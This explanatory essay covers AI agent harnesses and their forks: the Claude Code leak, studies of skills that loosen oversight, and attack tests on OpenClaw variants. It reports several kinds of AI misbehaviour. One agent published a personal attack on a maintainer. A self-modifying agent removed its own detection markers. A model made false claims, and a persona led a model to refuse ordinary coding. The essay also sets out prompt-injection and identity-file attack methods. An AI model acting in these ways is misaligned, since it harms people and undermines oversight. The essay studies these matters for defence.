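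Prompts are especially hard to keep secret because the model has to receive them as text to follow them, and anything in a model's input may end up in its output. People have repeatedly recovered hidden prompts, including the tool instructions for Claude 4.

A harness is easier to hide on the provider's servers, but a coding agent's harness has to go out to every customer. Developers can make its code hard to read, but they have to get this right with every update.

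Weights and service-side screening are easier to keep closed because a company can run both without sending them to customers. Withholding works better for the safeguards that someone who forks the text or harness can't remove anyway.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included a 59.8-megabyte debugging file in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, which it published on npm, a public registry from which developers install software. The file was a source map, which links the compressed code a computer runs to the readable code programmers wrote. According to Trend Micro, the software Anthropic used to build the package creates source maps unless someone excludes them. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) says the file also pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's cloud storage.

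The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file, which exposed about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code, and posted about it on X. Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it exposed no customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the team had done one of several manual release steps incorrectly.

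The 2026 leak was the second such accident. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in February 2025, and Anthropic then had the copies removed. GitHub (2025) acted against a network of just 15 repositories. Outside developers had also partly reverse-engineered the program before the second leak, so its general design was already known. Axios judged that the main new information in 2026 was the roadmap, including dozens of features that looked finished but hadn't shipped.

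Some of the exposed trade secrets were useful to the public as well as to rivals. *Inside Claude Code* describes an "undercover mode" in which the agent can contribute to public software projects without leaving a sign of its involvement. The files also recorded that version 8 of an unreleased model, Capybara, made false or exaggerated claims around 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. This information could help customers decide how far to trust the product, and could help volunteers who wondered who had written the code they were reviewing.

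The model's weights did not leak, so Anthropic's training and screening still applied to anyone who ran the leaked harness with Claude. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal systems might help sophisticated attackers get around existing safeguards. This risk is plausible, but Paz was not reporting an actual attack.

#### The takedown

Anthropic withdrew the package, but within hours people had put copies all over GitHub. The company then sent GitHub a request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright holders ask a website to remove infringing copies without first going to court. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that GitHub's published note on the request described action against an "entire network of 8.1K repositories".

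*The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) gives that figure as the number of notices in its headline, but as the number of repositories later in the text. GitHub's wording supports the repository count. GitHub received only 2,661 takedown notices in all of 2025, affecting about 47,000 repositories, so 8,100 separate notices in a day would have been extraordinary.

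One complaint could reach so far because GitHub treats an original repository and all its forks as a network, which it can disable as a whole. In *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub promised not to disable forks automatically when it removed the parent, unless the notice explicitly included them. But if a network has more than 100 repositories and the complainant says that "all or most" of the forks infringe as much as the parent does, GitHub may disable them all. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Anthropic made such a claim.

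The claim was badly wrong, because many of the disabled forks were of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, which people fork to suggest changes. The developer Theo Browne's fork was disabled even though it contained no leaked code, only an edit to a skill. Another developer's fork contained only skills, examples and documentation. The most likely explanation is that someone had put the leaked source into a fork in the same network as Anthropic's public repository.

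Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, about 1.2% of the number first disabled, and GitHub could restore the rest. Cherny said that disabling legitimate forks "was not intentional".

Many of the 8,100 repositories contained no leaked code, so the removals can't show how widely the leak had spread, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* uses them that way. *Inside Claude Code* gives a higher figure of more than 40,000 forks, which may include forks of rewritten versions. The copying was certainly fast, but neither figure is a reliable count of leaked copies.

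The rule for large networks has since affected far more repositories. In November 2026, a complaint about four files in Wand-Enhancer, a tool that unlocks paid features in a gaming app, led GitHub to act against 102,000 repositories. In *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*, Van der Sar found that the main project was back online without the four files, while at least some older forks remained disabled. A takedown can therefore disable innocent people's forks and still leave the project available.

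#### What remained

After the takedown, PiunikaWeb found that direct copies were harder to locate, which matters if the aim is to stop casual users from downloading them. But an order to GitHub doesn't remove files from people's computers or other websites, and it did not reach the rewritten versions.

The best known of these, Claw-Code, appeared overnight. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the agent's core in Python, and the project received about 100,000 stars. It was still online when Jenkins wrote about it at the end of April, though no court had decided whether such a rewrite infringes copyright. At least one other person published a fork of the leaked code with its safeguards removed.

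In earlier decades, rewriting half a million lines would have taken a team many months, and a company could have changed its product in the meantime. With a coding agent, Jin reproduced Claude Code in a night, though only its core. A takedown aimed at literal copies is now a weaker form of recall, because people who can describe how a harness works can ask an agent to build another.

Criminals took advantage of the interest in Claude Code. Trend Micro found attackers using it as bait for malware, part of a series of AI-themed lures that had begun by February 2026, before the leak. PiunikaWeb also reported suspicious npm packages aimed at developers trying to compile the leaked source. The fear of impostors is justified, but keeping the code closed did not prevent them. An impostor mainly needs a famous name and a victim who can't easily tell which download is real. A leak makes this worse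 because people who want the code have no official copy to compare with the one they find.

Claude Code is harder to keep secret than most agents because few have so many people waiting to copy them. Less famous products may keep their code private for years. Even with Claude Code, secrecy helped Anthropic, since for about 13 months after the first leak, competitors had to guess at most of what the company was building.

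### Withholding for ever, delaying, and publishing only the text

A company that wants to keep its harness secret permanently has to protect it in every release, because one failure is enough for someone to copy it. Anthropic failed twice in a little over a year. Permanent secrecy still makes sense for passwords and for a running agent's private memories, where outsiders' curiosity is a poor reason to expose anyone. It is much harder to maintain for a program installed on every customer's laptop. If a safeguard would stop working once people could read it, the developer should plan for that and add a backup.

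Delay is easier to defend. It resembles the staged disclosure that Hall and colleagues describe, in which a developer learns of a fault privately and repairs it before the public sees the details. An agent developer could give outside reviewers the code some weeks early and fix what they find before publishing. If the review goes badly, the developer can still decide not to publish, which is no longer possible after release.

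Delaying publication postpones harmful forks rather than preventing them, and the wait is useful only if somebody uses it for testing or repairs. A delay also needs a deadline, or at least a stated condition for release, because otherwise outsiders can't tell it from a refusal. Rivals gain less from a delayed release because the published version is no longer the newest, so a company could release an older harness and keep its roadmap private.

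Publishing the text without the code is roughly what Anthropic does for Claude's chat products, though it leaves out part of the text. This shows readers what the company wants the model to do without revealing the coded checks to attackers. It is a reasonable compromise for a chatbot, because much of what matters to a reader is in the instructions. For an agent that can delete files, the instructions are less reliable than the code. A reader can see the rule "ask before deleting anything" but not whether any code enforces it or whether the harness loads it at all.

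Forkers get the agent's name and manner without its permission checks. If they replace those checks carelessly, the fork will sound like the original and promise the same caution, but with much less to enforce it.

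## Do forks remove safeguards?

Some forks openly remove safeguards. In *free-code*, the GitHub user win4r advertised a fork of the leaked Claude Code without the safety instructions that Anthropic adds to the model's prompt, and noted that the model's own training still applied. A safeguard can sit in four places, and the fork changes only those that a forker controls. win4r published no test of how Claude's behavior changes without the added instructions.

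Researchers studying how common such removals are have mostly looked at skills, because these instruction packages are largely plain text and GitHub keeps a history of every public copy. In the copies they examined, people rarely changed the text about safety or human control. Where that text was weak, it had usually been weak in the original.

### What people change in a copied skill

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, started with all 67,264 public forks of six popular skill collections. They first dropped any fork last changed within five minutes of its creation, assuming nobody had worked on it. That left 6,516, so more than nine in ten forks were probably bookmarks or untouched copies.

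The researchers compared every branch (a separate line of versions within a repository) of the remaining forks with the original collection. They kept changes that were unique to one owner and altered a skill already in the original. They excluded new skills, deleted skills and routine updates from upstream. After removing duplicates, they had 1,220 sets of changes, of which 1,126 contained at least one change that fitted their categories.

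A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the changes into 46 types, and two of the researchers checked a sample. In the random part of that sample, they kept about 96% of the model's labels but found it had missed about 16% of the labels it should have given. The count for any one type is therefore more likely to be slightly low than slightly high. The last row of the table comes from a separate automated search.

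| What the forker did | Share of the 1,126 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Added a hard constraint | 14.6% | about 164 |
| Relaxed or removed a constraint | 9.2% | about 104 |
| Added safety instructions | 1.9% | about 21 |
| Added security-sensitive content | 18.6% | 209 |

The same set of changes can appear in several rows. Forkers added firm rules about one and a half times as often as they relaxed them, which is mildly reassuring. But a "constraint" here is any firm rule, and many have nothing to do with safety. For example, a forker who deletes a skill's rule that the agent must write a test before any code has relaxed a constraint without putting anyone in danger. The 104 cases of relaxed constraints are therefore not a count of lost safeguards. A lost safeguard could also be recorded under another type, such as the removal of a step from a procedure.

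The figure for added safety instructions is also narrow, because Wu and colleagues had separate categories for asking the user's permission and for safety checks in scripts. Neither category was among the ten most common, so each appeared in at most about 100 sets of changes.

The 18.6% is the easiest figure to misread, because the search matched text patterns without accounting for the meaning of the surrounding sentence. The patterns included references to password files (149 sets of changes), requests to outside websites (66) and commands classed as dangerous (28). A new line forbidding the agent to open a credentials file could match, and so could a line telling it to open one. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a match as something to review, not as a confirmed risk. Their more useful finding is that 73.1% of the matches were in a skill's instructions or documentation, where someone who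 reviews only the code would miss them.

Most forkers had ordinary aims. Most often, they rewrote a skill's description so that the agent would find it at the right moment. They also added steps, translated the text or adapted it to a different agent. But they described their edits badly. In 277 sets that the researchers checked by hand, the forkers' notes mentioned on average 63% of the types of change in the files, and about 60% of the types they mentioned weren't in the files. Anyone looking for a removed safeguard therefore has to compare the text.

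One collection, Superpowers, accounts for 694 of the 1,126 sets. When Wu and colleagues gave it less weight, the share adding constraints fell to 10.6% and the share relaxing them fell to 6.3%, so the ratio between them barely changed. However, relaxed constraints appeared in forks of only three of the six collections. The results describe users of a few popular collections, and users of obscure ones may behave differently.

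### Instructions that loosen human oversight

*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026), a larger study more closely related to safety, looked for instructions that change how much control a person has over an agent. An instruction loosens oversight if, for example, it lets the agent act without approval, skip a check or leave something out of its report. An instruction that does the reverse tightens oversight.

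They used GitSkills, a dataset of 3.8 million skill files from public GitHub repositories. After removing exact duplicates, files in other languages and files that weren't really skills, they had 1.53 million. Nobody could read that many, so they worked in stages:

1. They searched for 36 patterns of wording and found 1.37 million passages that might concern oversight.
2. One of the two researchers labelled or reviewed 2,097 of these passages. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 1,000 of them separately, as a check.
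3. They used the labels to build an automatic detector, which classified all the rest.

On the final test set of 400 passages, the human and the model agreed well, with a score of 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The detector was much less reliable. It found 37 of the 61 passages that loosened oversight and wrongly flagged about 16 others.

The detector found at least one instruction that loosened oversight in 5.8% of the skills, or about 88,000. It found at least one that tightened oversight in about 258,000, and some skills contained both. The count for loosening is probably too low, because the detector missed more instructions than it wrongly flagged, and the 36 patterns used in the original search also missed many. After checking 250 random skills, Sanko and Tian estimated that the patterns had caught only 32% of the loosening instructions, with a range of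 14% to 75%, and an even smaller share of the tightening ones.

Few of the loosening instructions look malicious. Many just stop a program from pausing to ask permission, which is sensible in an automated test and risky on someone's main computer. The trouble is that 70% of them applied everywhere, with no condition limiting them to the setting the author had in mind. They were also more common in skills that can do more damage. Among skills with similar amounts of text about oversight, those that ran shell commands or installed software had 1.8 times the odds of containing one. About 12,500 skills combined a loosening instruction with administrator rights, destructive commands or code run straight from the internet. (Skills that mentioned passwords or keys were less likely to loosen oversight, so some authors do seem to take more care where it matters.)

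#### Edited copies

To study how people change skills when they copy them, Sanko and Tian grouped near-identical skills into families and treated the oldest member of each as the original. The 118,076 families had 558,531 members, so about 440,000 were edited copies. The text about oversight was unchanged in about 411,000 of the copies (93.4%) and changed in roughly 29,000.

Sanko and Tian don't say whether the 93.4% includes copies of skills that never had any text about oversight. Only about a third of all the skills had a passage that matched their search. If a similar share of edited copies did, and the figure covers all of them, then only about 148,000 copies had any such text to change, and the 29,000 would be up to a fifth of those. That would be more worrying than one in fifteen, though most people would still have left the text alone.

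The edits that touched oversight showed no clear drift towards loosening or tightening it. Loosening instructions made up 20.3% of the relevant passages that people added and 20.2% of those they removed. The uncertainty is about five percentage points either way, so there could still be a small drift. When Sanko and Tian treated the most-copied member of each family as the original, they found a slight shift towards loosening, which was statistically clear in two of five versions of the analysis. Edited copies also tend to grow, so they gained more text of every kind than they lost, including loosening instructions.

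The study also partly tests Hendrycks's worry that the least restricted versions will spread fastest. If people preferred skills that loosened oversight, those skills should make up a larger share of all files, counting every exact copy, than of distinct skills. Their share was slightly smaller, at 5.4% of all files against 5.8% of distinct skills. The share of skills that tightened oversight fell more, from 16.9% of distinct skills to 14.4% of all files. People didn't seem to choose skills for looser or tighter oversight. These results don't support the idea that text spreads because it loosens oversight, though they are weak evidence about whole agents, where an operator notices every interruption.

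The loosening instructions spread because a few originals were popular. Of the families that carried such instructions, 2.4% accounted for half of all copies of oversight-loosening skills. When the text did change, the most frequent edits came from new releases of the same skill packs. One kind of release, for instance, dropped a request to check with the user before moving on. Everyone who updates then gets the weaker version without choosing it. The concentration of copies in a few families also makes repair easier. Sanko and Tian calculate that fixing the 100 worst families would reach almost a quarter of the affected copies.

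### Copies that miss later repairs

A third study, *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026), matched 2,462 software-engineering skills in GitHub projects to their sources on skills.sh, a large public registry. About three quarters (1,841) were nearly verbatim copies. The researchers then read 188 of the copies that people had altered when adopting them. Only about three changed the rules for how the agent deals with its user, such as when to ask for confirmation.

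The matching relied on skills keeping their original names, so it missed renamed or heavily rewritten copies. The true share of unchanged copies is probably lower. Still, this study and Sanko and Tian's both found, using different data and methods, that people usually inherit the rules about human control without editing them.

Keeping inherited rules helps only if the rules are good and stay good. Gao and colleagues found 1,295 copies unchanged since adoption. For 40.2% of these, about 520, the original's author had since published an update that never reached the copy. Even people who maintained their copies seldom brought in changes from the original. Of 689 cases where both the copy and the original had changed, 429 copies diverged from the original.

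Missing an update can be far more serious for a whole agent than for a single skill. OpenClaw's maintainers have published 535 of the security reports they received and closed another 746 as invalid. They say that fewer reports have come in as they strengthened the system. An early fork that stopped taking updates may therefore be much less safe than the current version of OpenClaw, even though nobody removed a safeguard from it.

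### Can scanners find the loosened skills?

If most weak instructions come from upstream, a registry could in principle catch them before anyone downloads them. Companies already offer scanners that check skills for malicious content. Sanko and Tian tested two open-source scanners, Cisco's skill-scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, on the same 400 test passages. Each can run on fixed rules alone or also use a language model, in this case GPT-5.4. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 their own definitions and asked it directly whether each passage loosened oversight.

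| Method | Found, out of 61 | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, fixed rules | 1 | 14% |
| Cisco with GPT-5.4 | 9 | 39% |
| SkillSpector, fixed rules | 13 | 21% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 28 | 27% |
| Keyword search | 50 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 with the researchers' definitions | 37 | 71% |

The two scanners together found 31 of the 61 with GPT-5.4's help. In most set-ups, about a quarter of their flags were wrongly placed on instructions that tightened oversight, apparently because a rule against a risky action mentions that action, just as an instruction to take it would.

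SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 raised some kind of warning on 90% of the skills whose test passage loosened oversight, 79% of those whose passage tightened it, and 85% of those whose passage did neither. An operator who sees a warning on nearly every skill will soon stop reading the warnings.

The Cisco and NVIDIA scanners look for attacks, and an instruction to skip a confirmation isn't one. The last row of the table suggests an easy improvement, because the same model did much better when the researchers asked it about oversight instead of malice. It still missed 24 of the 61, so a registry that asked the better question would reduce the problem but couldn't guarantee that any given skill is free of it. Because the sample is small, the plausible range for the share caught is wide, from about half to almost three quarters.

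### What the counts leave out

All three studies cover public repositories, but most changes to a personal agent probably happen in private folders. Someone who strips an agent's limits to commit fraud has even less reason to publish the result, so the public data mostly covers the people we need to worry about least.

The studies also cover skills, not whole agents. A skill can cancel a written rule, but if the harness has a coded check, the skill can at most persuade the agent to use whatever exceptions the check allows. Removing the check requires editing the harness, and none of the three studies looked at forks of a harness. They therefore don't cover win4r's fork. They also don't cover OpenClaw's tens of thousands of forks, although most of those may be untouched copies, like the forks that Wu and colleagues discarded.

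Nor do the counts measure behaviour. Sanko and Tian are explicit that they studied what skills contain and not how agents act.

A low average is also weak evidence about the worst cases. Suppose that 1,000 people fork an agent and 999 of them keep every safeguard. If the last one sells a stripped version to a gang that sends thousands of scam messages a day, that fork accounts for 0.1% of the copies and nearly all of the harm. The studies are good evidence that ordinary users aren't widely removing safeguards, but they can't show how many people do it on purpose or how many others use the resulting forks.

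A count of what people published would also miss changes that an agent makes to itself. In 2025, one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research agent that rewrites its own code, removed the markers its developers used to detect made-up tool results. That was an experiment, but by May 2026 *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) had listed the ability to modify their own code as a distinguishing feature of OpenClaw and similar agents.

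### Versions built to be safer

Some people fork an agent because they think the original is too permissive. OpenClaw's default settings, for example, are designed for one trusted operator, and its developers state that commands run on the host machine without asking for approval. That may suit a hobbyist with a spare computer, but a company that wants to give the agent to 500 employees needs something stricter.

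The stricter versions change different things:

- **ShieldClaw** is a fork of OpenClaw for command-line environments that the operator doesn't trust. According to Pkg Stats' *ShieldClaw*, it confines the agent to its workspace folder.
- **safe-openclaw** deals with who can reach the agent and its keys. The developer of safe-openclaw objected that OpenClaw came without a login and stored access keys as readable text. This version requires a password, encrypts the keys and hides secrets.
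- **NemoClaw** restricts outgoing connections to an approved list. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, the rules can go down to the kind of web request.

NanoClaw goes further and replaces the code. It appears to be a new program rather than a strict fork, but it is a direct response to OpenClaw. Its author wrote in the README that they "wouldn't have been able to sleep" if they had given such complex software full access to their life. OpenClaw then had nearly half a million lines of code and relied on permission checks inside a single running program. An attacker who gets past a check in that design is already inside the program that holds everything else.

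NanoClaw instead runs each active session in its own container, an environment that the operating system seals off. NanoCo, the company that maintains it, says a separate vault handles access keys by default, so the agent never holds them directly and a malicious email can't trick it into revealing them. NanoClaw's code is also short enough for one person to read, which matters for forks because people need to understand a safeguard to preserve it.

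*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 31 agents, OpenClaw and 30 similar ones. The short descriptions of about seven of the 31 mention isolation, sandboxing or some other security feature. These descriptions are not test results, but they show that forkers and rewriters compete on safety as well as on convenience.

Adding safeguards doesn't always require a fork. United Nations University wanted to offer OpenClaw to many users at once, so its team put a sign-in system and hardened containers around the program without changing its code. This makes it much easier to keep installing OpenClaw's security fixes. The maintainer of a fork with stricter checks has to merge each fix into altered code, and if they lose interest, the fork meant to be more secure can be left with faults that OpenClaw fixed long ago.

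### Do the safer versions withstand attacks?

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared OpenClaw with two stricter related agents, NemoClaw and SeClaw. They built 406 tasks in which an attacker tries to misuse the agent, for instance with a malicious skill, tampered memory or hidden instructions in a document. They planted fake passwords and keys in each agent's workspace, and an automatic checker recorded whether these leaked, whether the tampering lasted and whether the agent departed from its user's instructions. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

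| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2 | 68.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4 | 55.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 45.1 | 49.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 20.9 |
| Average | 53.5 | 51.7 | 34.9 |

SeClaw did best on average, but it mainly helped the two GPT models. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness made little difference, and about one attack in five succeeded on each. An operator running GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw could have got nearly the same improvement by switching to either SeClaw or Claude. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the exact rates are already old. The more durable result is that a stricter fork tested with one model may do little for an operator who uses another.

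Part of SeClaw's lead comes from leaving features out. It does not load plugins (add-on programs that run inside the harness) that come bundled with a skill. Attacks using malicious plugins of this kind succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was used, and never on SeClaw. This makes SeClaw safer, but users lose a way to extend their agent, and some will want it back.

SeClaw's active defences had mixed results. A check on skills' privileges cut the success rate of the attacks it was meant to stop by 28 percentage points, but a check on the agent's memory cut the success rate of the relevant attacks by one point, which is negligible. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, hidden instructions in documents worked more often on SeClaw (71%) than on OpenClaw (58%). Niu and colleagues attribute this model's worse results to SeClaw's more structured tools. The model left secrets out of free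 text but entered them in required fields. A fork meant to add safeguards can therefore make the agent less safe with a particular model.

NemoClaw's poor result shows that its agent is about as easy to fool as OpenClaw's, but it is less clear how much damage a fooled agent could do outside the test. Niu and colleagues tested a version from March 2026 and describe its main addition as a separation between the harness and the process that runs the tools. Because they simulated Google's services on the test machine so that no real data would leave it, NVIDIA's list of permitted connections would have had little to block, although it might well stop a real theft.

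Companies also adapt OpenClaw to make it easier to use, which can have the opposite effect on safety. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 attack tests on OpenClaw and five products that Chinese companies built on it, including Tencent's QClaw and Moonshot AI's KimiClaw. All six showed substantial risk, but their weaknesses differed. QClaw was especially prone to exposing credentials, while Zhipu AI's AutoClaw was weaker at stopping attackers from gaining higher privileges.

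Most of these comparisons mix the effect of the harness with that of the model, because the products don't all use the same model. The fairest comparison is between OpenClaw and KimiClaw, which Wang and colleagues tested with the same model, Kimi K2.5. Attempts to spread from one machine to others succeeded 8% of the time on OpenClaw and 67% on KimiClaw. These percentages come from a small number of tests (they fit one success in 12 and eight in 12), but the gap is wide.

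Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to KimiClaw's harness, which coordinates tools more deeply, continues more readily through long tasks and permits more while it runs. Customers want most of these qualities in an assistant, but the same qualities helped the attacks succeed. The difference didn't depend on anyone deleting a safeguard. KimiClaw even has an extra one, a filter that blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms before they reach the agent.

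## How far does an identity file decide an agent's values and conduct?

A fork that changes only SOUL.md matters only as far as the model acts on the new text. People were giving agents new goals in plain text years before OpenClaw. In April 2023 someone set up Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, under the name ChaosGPT and gave it goals that included destroying humanity. The agent pursued them by searching the web for powerful weapons and posting threats on Twitter, but it got no further, as the models of 2023 could rarely carry out a long plan. Agents are now much more capable, and in February 2026 one appears to have attacked a real person, although its identity file was far milder than ChaosGPT's goals.

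### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Coding agents had been sending the project a lot of poor work, so the maintainers required a person who understood the code to take responsibility for every contribution. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of several posts on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, describes how an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement anyway. Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine.

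Shambaugh had also written up this task for a beginner to learn from, which had taken longer than making the change would have. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh adds that the maintainers later decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name. According to the extract in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent claimed that Shambaugh had closed the request only because AI agents weren't welcome, and complained of "gatekeeping". It had researched Shambaugh online and got some facts wrong. It later published an apology, but the attack stayed up. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post.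 Willison concluded from the account's profile and behaviour that the agent was running on OpenClaw.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In an account quoted on The Shamblog, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers. The agent had standing instructions to find bugs, submit fixes, respond on GitHub and blog often about its work.

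The operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the usual answer was "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and said that the only reaction afterwards was to tell the agent to be more professional. (Whether an operator can escape legal responsibility this way is a separate question.)

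### The published SOUL.md

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md. The table compares it with the version of OpenClaw's default file that Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* about three months after the attack.

| Subject | OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
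| Opinions | Have opinions; disagreeing is allowed | Have strong opinions and stop hedging |
| Conflict | No line on this | "Don't stand down", and push back against people or AI |
| Public actions | Be careful with emails, tweets and anything public | No line on this |
| Limits | Several boundaries, such as keeping private things private | Don't be "an asshole" or leak private information; "Everything else is fair game" |
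| Changes to the file | The agent may update it and should tell the user | The same |

Rathbun's file contains no order to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for bypassing a model's training. Someone who wanted a blunt coding assistant could have written most of it. But nearly all the changes encourage the agent to think more highly of itself, argue more and hesitate less. The file also lacks the caution about public actions, which may matter as much as anything in it, because a blog post about a named person is a public action.

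### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave odds for each:

- **The agent wrote and published the attack on its own (75%).** The code request, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity. The long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. Their style was typical of AI text, while the operator's own post had spelling mistakes and wandered. The apology also didn't fit a deliberate troll.
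- **The operator ordered the attack or approved it (20%).** The operator is anonymous, could have sent messages throughout the 59 hours, and may have invented the SOUL.md. Nobody outside has logs of what the agent did beyond GitHub.
- **A person pretended to be an agent (5%).** No agent was known to have done this before, and people do pose as agents. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that people were behind 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

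These odds are the careful personal judgement of the attack's target. The evidence in the first item is also weak, because much of it shows only that a machine wrote the text. An operator who ordered the attack would have got the same speed and style. The choice between the first two explanations therefore depends mainly on the operator's denial, the apology and the agent's GitHub comments, where it wrote that corrective guidance came only afterwards.

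If the operator told the truth, the case shows that an agent can attack a named person without anyone asking it to or using special tricks. It can't show that SOUL.md caused the attack, because nobody has rerun the events with the default file and outsiders don't know which of the operator's models wrote the post.

The other instructions may have mattered just as much. An agent that has to blog often and answer critics without asking first is already likely to publish something regrettable. Before the operator released the file, Shambaugh had described how the default text might lead to the same result. An agent that sees itself as a coding specialist could take a rejection as an attack on its purpose, and an angry post would be a "resourceful, opinionated" response. A coded check that held each post for approval would have given the operator a chance to stop the angry post, whatever SOUL.md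 contained.

### Identity files and style

In an experiment, unlike in the Rathbun case, researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. Wilson and colleagues ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent kept the default files. Four others had different identity files, four ran on different models, and four had different rules and memory settings.

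| What differed | Mean words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 9 to 261 | 3 to 33 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 14 to 20 | 1 to 6 |
| Rules and memory | 66 to 93 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 11 |
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 11 | 8 |

The identity file had the largest effect on length and disagreement. The agent that averaged nine words had instructions in its file to make rare, confident remarks, while the one that averaged 261 had instructions to explain things. An agent designed to be contrary used disagreement phrases three times as often as the default agent. This fits the suspicion that Rathbun was more combative because of its file, although the phrases counted include "but" and "however", which are much milder than a personal attack.

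Each setting had only one agent, so some of the differences could be chance. In every session, the scheduled message also reminded agents in the identity-file group, but not those in the model group, to engage "per your SOUL.md personality". This probably made the file seem more influential than it would be in ordinary use. Wilson and colleagues conclude that no part of the set-up dominates every kind of behaviour, and they measured style and activity, not harm.

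### Tampered identity files

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured harm from attacks on an OpenClaw agent connected to Gmail, a folder of files and a test account with the payment service Stripe. They defined 12 harmful outcomes, such as leaking a passport scan, refunding recent payments or permanently deleting emails. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without first asking for confirmation.

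In the main test, the researchers tried to get the agent to write misleading text into its own identity files, then sent a request in a new session that could lead to the harmful action. In another version, they inserted the misleading text themselves. The table shows how often the harmful action followed, in per cent.

| Model | No tampering | Agent asked to change its files | Changed text already in place |
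|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7 | 75.4 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 63.1 | 76.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 33.1 | 60.8 |

The last column shows the case closest to a fork, because someone who publishes doctored identity files doesn't need the agent to agree to the edit. The doctored text led to harm in most cases on every model.

SOUL.md alone may not have this much power, because Wang and colleagues count four files as "identity", including AGENTS.md and USER.md, which describes the owner. In their worked example, the attacker adds a false backup address to USER.md. When the owner later asks for a backup of some credentials, the agent sends them to the attacker. The agent still treats the credentials as sensitive, but it has been misled about whose address it is using, so its values could have stayed the same. Attacks that put false entries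 in the agent's memory succeeded more often, at 74% on average against 64% for identity files.

Added text can also make an agent safer. Wang and colleagues added rules to AGENTS.md about confirming outside actions and taking care with irreversible ones. With Sonnet 4.5, this cut the success rate of identity attacks from 85% to 49%. A skill with a checklist to follow before each action cut the rate to 9%, provided the agent loaded the skill at the start of the session. Neither defense worked nearly as well against malicious skills, which still succeeded at least 64% of the time. A skill can include a script, and the computer runs a script whether or not the model has read it.

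### The same text on different models

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the agent's design, not from any particular model. All four models did become much less safe. But the same attacks in the same harness also produced very different results on Opus 4.6 (33%) and Sonnet 4.5 (85%).

Harmless text can have very different effects too. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 12 programming tasks. They ran each task with no character and with three invented ones (a thorough engineer, a minimalist engineer and a research librarian). The librarian's biography contained no instructions about programming or mention of refusing anything.

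Claude Opus 4.8 included a disclaimer in 55 of 60 replies, typically that it was a librarian and not a programmer, and gave no code in 12. Its average share of tests passed fell from 92% to 67%. GPT-5.5 wrote the code without a disclaimer or refusal in all 59 of its complete replies, and its average fell only from 97% to 95%.

Salomon and colleagues noticed this pattern after the experiment, so they call it exploratory, but a difference of 55 to none is hard to attribute to chance. GPT-5.5 didn't ignore every character. The minimalist engineer, whose biography mentions that his code is short, shortened GPT-5.5's answers by 25% and Opus's by 30%. Someone who forks an agent and changes only its model may therefore also change the identity file's effect.

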